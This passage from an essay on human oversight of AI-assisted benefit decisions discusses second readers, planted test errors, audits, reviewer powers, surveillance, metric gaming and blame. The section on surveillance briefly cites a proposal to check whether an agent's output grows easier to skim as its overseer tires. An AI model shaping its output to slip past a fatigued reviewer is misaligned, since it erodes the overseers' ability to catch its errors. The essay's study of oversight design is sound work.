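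The evidence for using a second reader is much stronger. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who did not know each other's results. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. They therefore accounted for about 12% of the cancers that screening found, but their recalls also led to further tests for 530 women without a cancer diagnosis. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, pairing radiologists raised the average share of cancers they caught from 63.9% to 68.6%. The choice of second reader also mattered, as two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found.

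These readers all looked at the image itself, so a second caseworker should get the file without the summary or the first caseworker's decision. Second reading doubles the work, but the office could reserve it for decisions to stop a benefit. A needless recall would correspond to a needless second discussion of a case, which usually does the claimant little harm.

Baggage screening also has a long-standing system for planting errors. Software occasionally projects a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. As Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, screeners get a message when they miss the planted image, when they spot it, and when they raise an alarm where there is none, whereas caseworkers rarely get feedback so quickly.

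Planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the system. A benefits office could plant errors without forging doctor's letters by removing one important fact from the summary of a closed case, as long as the results never reach a real claimant. One such case a day would give each caseworker about 220 a year. If a caseworker caught 60% of them, the office would know their true catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

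Audits re-examine past decisions. In breast screening, some missed cancers come to light later, so researchers can estimate how many the readers overlooked. But when a claimant wrongly loses a benefit and doesn't appeal, nothing later reveals the mistake. An audit of appeals alone would miss these cases, so auditors also need to reopen a random sample of uncontested decisions. Even the appeals may go unexamined. Day said that she and others at Cigna had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

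### From rejecting an output to redirecting the system

A reviewer can have time, training and a second reader and still be able to do no more than accept or reject what is on the screen. If the caseworker rejects "stop the benefit" and picks "cut the benefit" instead, the log records an override, but the case is still about lateness. To redirect it, the caseworker needs to be able to:

- reopen the question, so that it becomes whether the claimant had a good reason for missing the deadline
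- add an option, such as accepting the late report
- return the case for more information, for example from the claimant or the hospital, without falling behind on a target
- get the system's instructions changed, for example so that every summary mentions medical letters.

Caseworkers could use the first three powers themselves, because each affects one case and a supervisor can check what they did. Changing the instructions affects every claimant, so a caseworker who thought most medical letters were excuses could do as much harm with that power as a bad template does. It would be safer if caseworkers proposed changes and a named official tried the new instructions on old files, then accepted or refused them by a deadline and gave reasons. This division of powers is an untested suggestion.

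Day's career at Cigna shows the difference between correcting individual cases and changing what causes them. In her first years there, she noticed that some doctors were prescribing an expensive immune treatment when it made no medical sense. Cigna had no policy on when to use it, so she wrote one. By her account, this saved millions of dollars and Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options. Years later, she was correcting nurses' errors one file at a time. She complained to her managers by email and then to human resources, and on a recorded call her supervisor told her, "We have the same discussion every time we talk." Cigna says she raised her concerns through its ethics channels and that it found no wrongdoing.

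She had authority over individual cases throughout, but later she couldn't get the process changed. It may also matter that her first objection saved the company money while the later ones took up its time, though one person's experience can't show how Cigna treats objections in general.

Somebody also needs to collect and count reviewers' objections in one place. Suppose summaries omit a decisive document in one case in 200. A caseworker who reads 24 full files a day would see this about once every eight working days and might dismiss it as chance. Fifty such caseworkers would together see it six times a day. If they answered the question "Did the summary leave out anything important?" on screen, and their answers went to the official who controls the template, the pattern would be visible within a week. The office's contract would also have to require its supplier to act on what the office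 finds.

People will use these powers only if it is safe to do so. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, compares the authority to stop a decision to a red button and says that nobody will press it if there is a penalty. The penalty can be informal. If reopening a case takes 40 minutes and the daily target stays the same, the caseworker loses time needed for the next two files.

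### Surveillance, gaming and blame

An organisation has to monitor reviewers to find out whether they are really reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on each review and whether they disagree less as they tire. Their two new proposals are to check whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's output becomes easier to skim as its overseer gets tired. They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as judging performance.

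Cigna's spreadsheet shows how easily that can happen. The company first told Rucker and Armstrong that it did not use the spreadsheet to evaluate medical directors, but later said that managers might use the score as "one data point" when a doctor differed greatly from colleagues. A benefits office could reduce this risk by giving managers figures for whole teams and showing each caseworker's results only to that caseworker. Managers would then find it harder to notice a caseworker who needs help, but the change seems worthwhile unless the team's results are poor.

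Caseworkers and managers can also game these measures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for meeting it. If managers count the minutes that a file is open, caseworkers can leave it open without reading it, and if they count overrides, caseworkers can add needless ones. Planted errors are harder to game, but colleagues can warn each other about them, and a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate can have easy ones planted. The people who plant the errors should therefore not report to that manager.

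Finally, reviewers can be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that a person in a complex automated system can similarly end up bearing most of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. A caseworker with 58 seconds per case is in this position, because their name is on the decision but they can do very little to prevent a mistake about the hospital stay.

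An organisation can make such blame fairer by recording the conditions under which people decide. For each case, a log could store the day's caseload, the summary and options on the screen, and the version of the AI's instructions. If the claimant later proved that they had been in hospital, an investigator could check whether the caseworker had a realistic chance of finding out. If the caseload allowed only 58 seconds, the manager who set it should answer for the mistake. But if the caseworker had 20 minutes and didn't open the doctor's letter, even though the screen marked it as missing from the summary, they are partly responsible. Protecting reviewers from all blame would also be a mistake, because people who expect to answer for a decision may have more reason to look.
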